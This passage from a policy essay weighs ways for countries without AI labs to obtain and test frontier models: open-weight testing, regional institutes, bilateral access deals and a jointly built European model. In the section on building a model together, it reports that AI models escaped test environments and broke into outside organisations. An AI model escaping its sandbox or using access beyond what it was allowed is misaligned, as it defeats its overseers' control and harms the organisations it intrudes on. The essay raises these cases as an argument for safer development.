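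The supply of open models isn't guaranteed either. Reports in July said Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop its labs from releasing the next generation. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawfully obtained copies and the computers to run them. That protects a country's existing system, but that system will gradually fall behind the models attackers use.

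Regional institutes would make all this affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, including staff, costs tens of millions of dollars a year. If the bill were $20 million, ten neighbouring states could pay $2 million each, and those with a common language could share most of the results. A regional institute could also write the terms for a joint tender and check whether the winning company kept to them.

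A regional institute can find the weak systems that its members share, pass on warnings and send people to help after a break-in, even though it can't stop an attack that uses a model it has never seen. The attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed mostly used familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, so this work may protect the banks more than another evaluation would.

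### Making a deal with a host state

A bilateral deal could give defenders the same model that attackers might use, which is an advantage over the open-model route. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers (advanced economies outside the United States and China) should plan how to import American frontier AI. Leicht worries that countries that expect AI to become available everywhere will scramble for access at the last minute, on coercive terms. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts, covers both imports and a European frontier project. It concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

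A deal is also quicker than a treaty, because two governments can agree on secure buildings, vetted staff and a date without waiting for 190 others. For a country with close ties to Washington, this could be the fastest way to get a restricted model for defence and some time to test it.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced chips and AI models. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The Trump administration cancelled the rule four months later, so even the eighteen allies could not have planned around it for long.

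Europe has worried before about relying on technology that the United States controls. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China all developed their own satellite navigation systems. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even close allies never fully trust assurances of access.

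A deal addresses the objection about attacks only while it lasts, and the host could suspend it during an emergency in which the partner needs the model. The deal may also cover use of the model but not testing. A cautious government would ask for both in writing, along with a notice period and the right to share non-sensitive findings with other countries.

### Building a frontier model together

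The most ambitious alternative is for states without labs to build their own frontier model. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) recommend that mid-sized economies pool their computers, researchers and data, much as European countries did to create CERN and Airbus. They think a country acting alone must either depend on foreign models or avoid them and fall behind.

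Their figures show that the partners would need much more computing capacity. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Planned European centres with more than 100,000 chips each would help, but by mid-2026 a single American site, Colossus 2, had about 550,000 newer chips.

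They are more optimistic about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 came from, or were then working in, countries other than the United States and China. An inspiring project with good pay might persuade some of them to move. But the 87 include people who left home long ago for American labs, and citation counts often favor older work. These researchers might have a personal reason to join, but the figure doesn't show how many would.

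Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computer cluster will cost $20.6 billion. If ten countries split the cost of one run and one cluster equally, each would pay about $2.7 billion, and they would soon need to start on the next model.

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The non-profit laboratory will combine time on public computers with private money, including €800 million that companies have promised over five years, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier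 research lab* reports that the laboratory has initial funding of more than €1 billion and is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027. This is substantial funding for research, but far below the projected cost of keeping up with the frontier.

*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, gives another reason to build a model. (Hatz, of Uppsala University, also helped write the *Blueprint*.) A country that gets access to Mythos can use it to find flaws in software, but has no say in how Anthropic trained the model or how fast the company develops the next one. They point to July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. Anthropic then checked its records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations from test environments that should have been sealed. Giving more countries access to those models wouldn't have fixed the environments.

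Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that members of a partnership could influence training and testing from the start, for example by rewarding honesty and taking care not to reinforce bad behaviour. They accept that joint ownership doesn't automatically make a lab careful. They also concede that Europe has only about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power, and that nobody has shown that newer methods of training across several sites work for the largest models.

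This is a good argument for having a say in a model's development, but it applies only to the partnership's own model. Even if the partners build a very safe model, an attacker can still use a less safe American or Chinese one against their banks. A capable joint model would at least give members a defensive tool that Washington couldn't withdraw by telling an American lab to switch it off. If the supervisor's country weren't a member, it would have one more foreign lab to ask for access.

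### Would the alternatives strengthen an international body?

Open-weight testing would probably strengthen an international body. It would give the body useful work when host states refused access, and train people who could later test closed models. Regional institutes could serve as its local branches if they used compatible methods and published results in the same format. With tested open-weight models as an alternative, the banks could also make a more believable threat to stop buying from an uncooperative lab.

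Bilateral deals are more likely to divide the body's supporters. In the earlier example, 100 states together spend $500 million. If ten rich members account for $400 million of that and leave because the host offers them private deals, only $100 million remains. Testing would then be worth the $40 million the lab risked only if the lab saw at least a 40% chance of losing the remaining customers, compared with 8% before. The other 90 states would also have lost their best testers.

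The rich members could prevent this by refusing any deal that bars them from taking part in the international body or sharing non-sensitive results with it. They may not want to risk their own access for the sake of others, but they have some selfish reasons to do so. A host can suspend a private deal more easily when no other state will object, and an attacker can reach the rich members' banks through a weak bank elsewhere.

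A joint frontier model could help or hurt these states' access to safety assurance. It would compete with the body for money and for people who understand these models. EFAI's first €1 billion could instead fund a $10-million-a-year testing team at each of the 27 UN-supported regional centres for about four years. A lab that threatens America's lead could also make the US government more secretive.

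A credible alternative can persuade a stronger country to negotiate. In 2004, before Europe had launched its first Galileo satellite, the United States signed an agreement to make GPS and Galileo work together. EFAI could have a similar effect on testing if its seven governments let an international team examine its models before release and published the results. An American lab bidding for European public contracts would then find it harder to argue that such testing was impossible.
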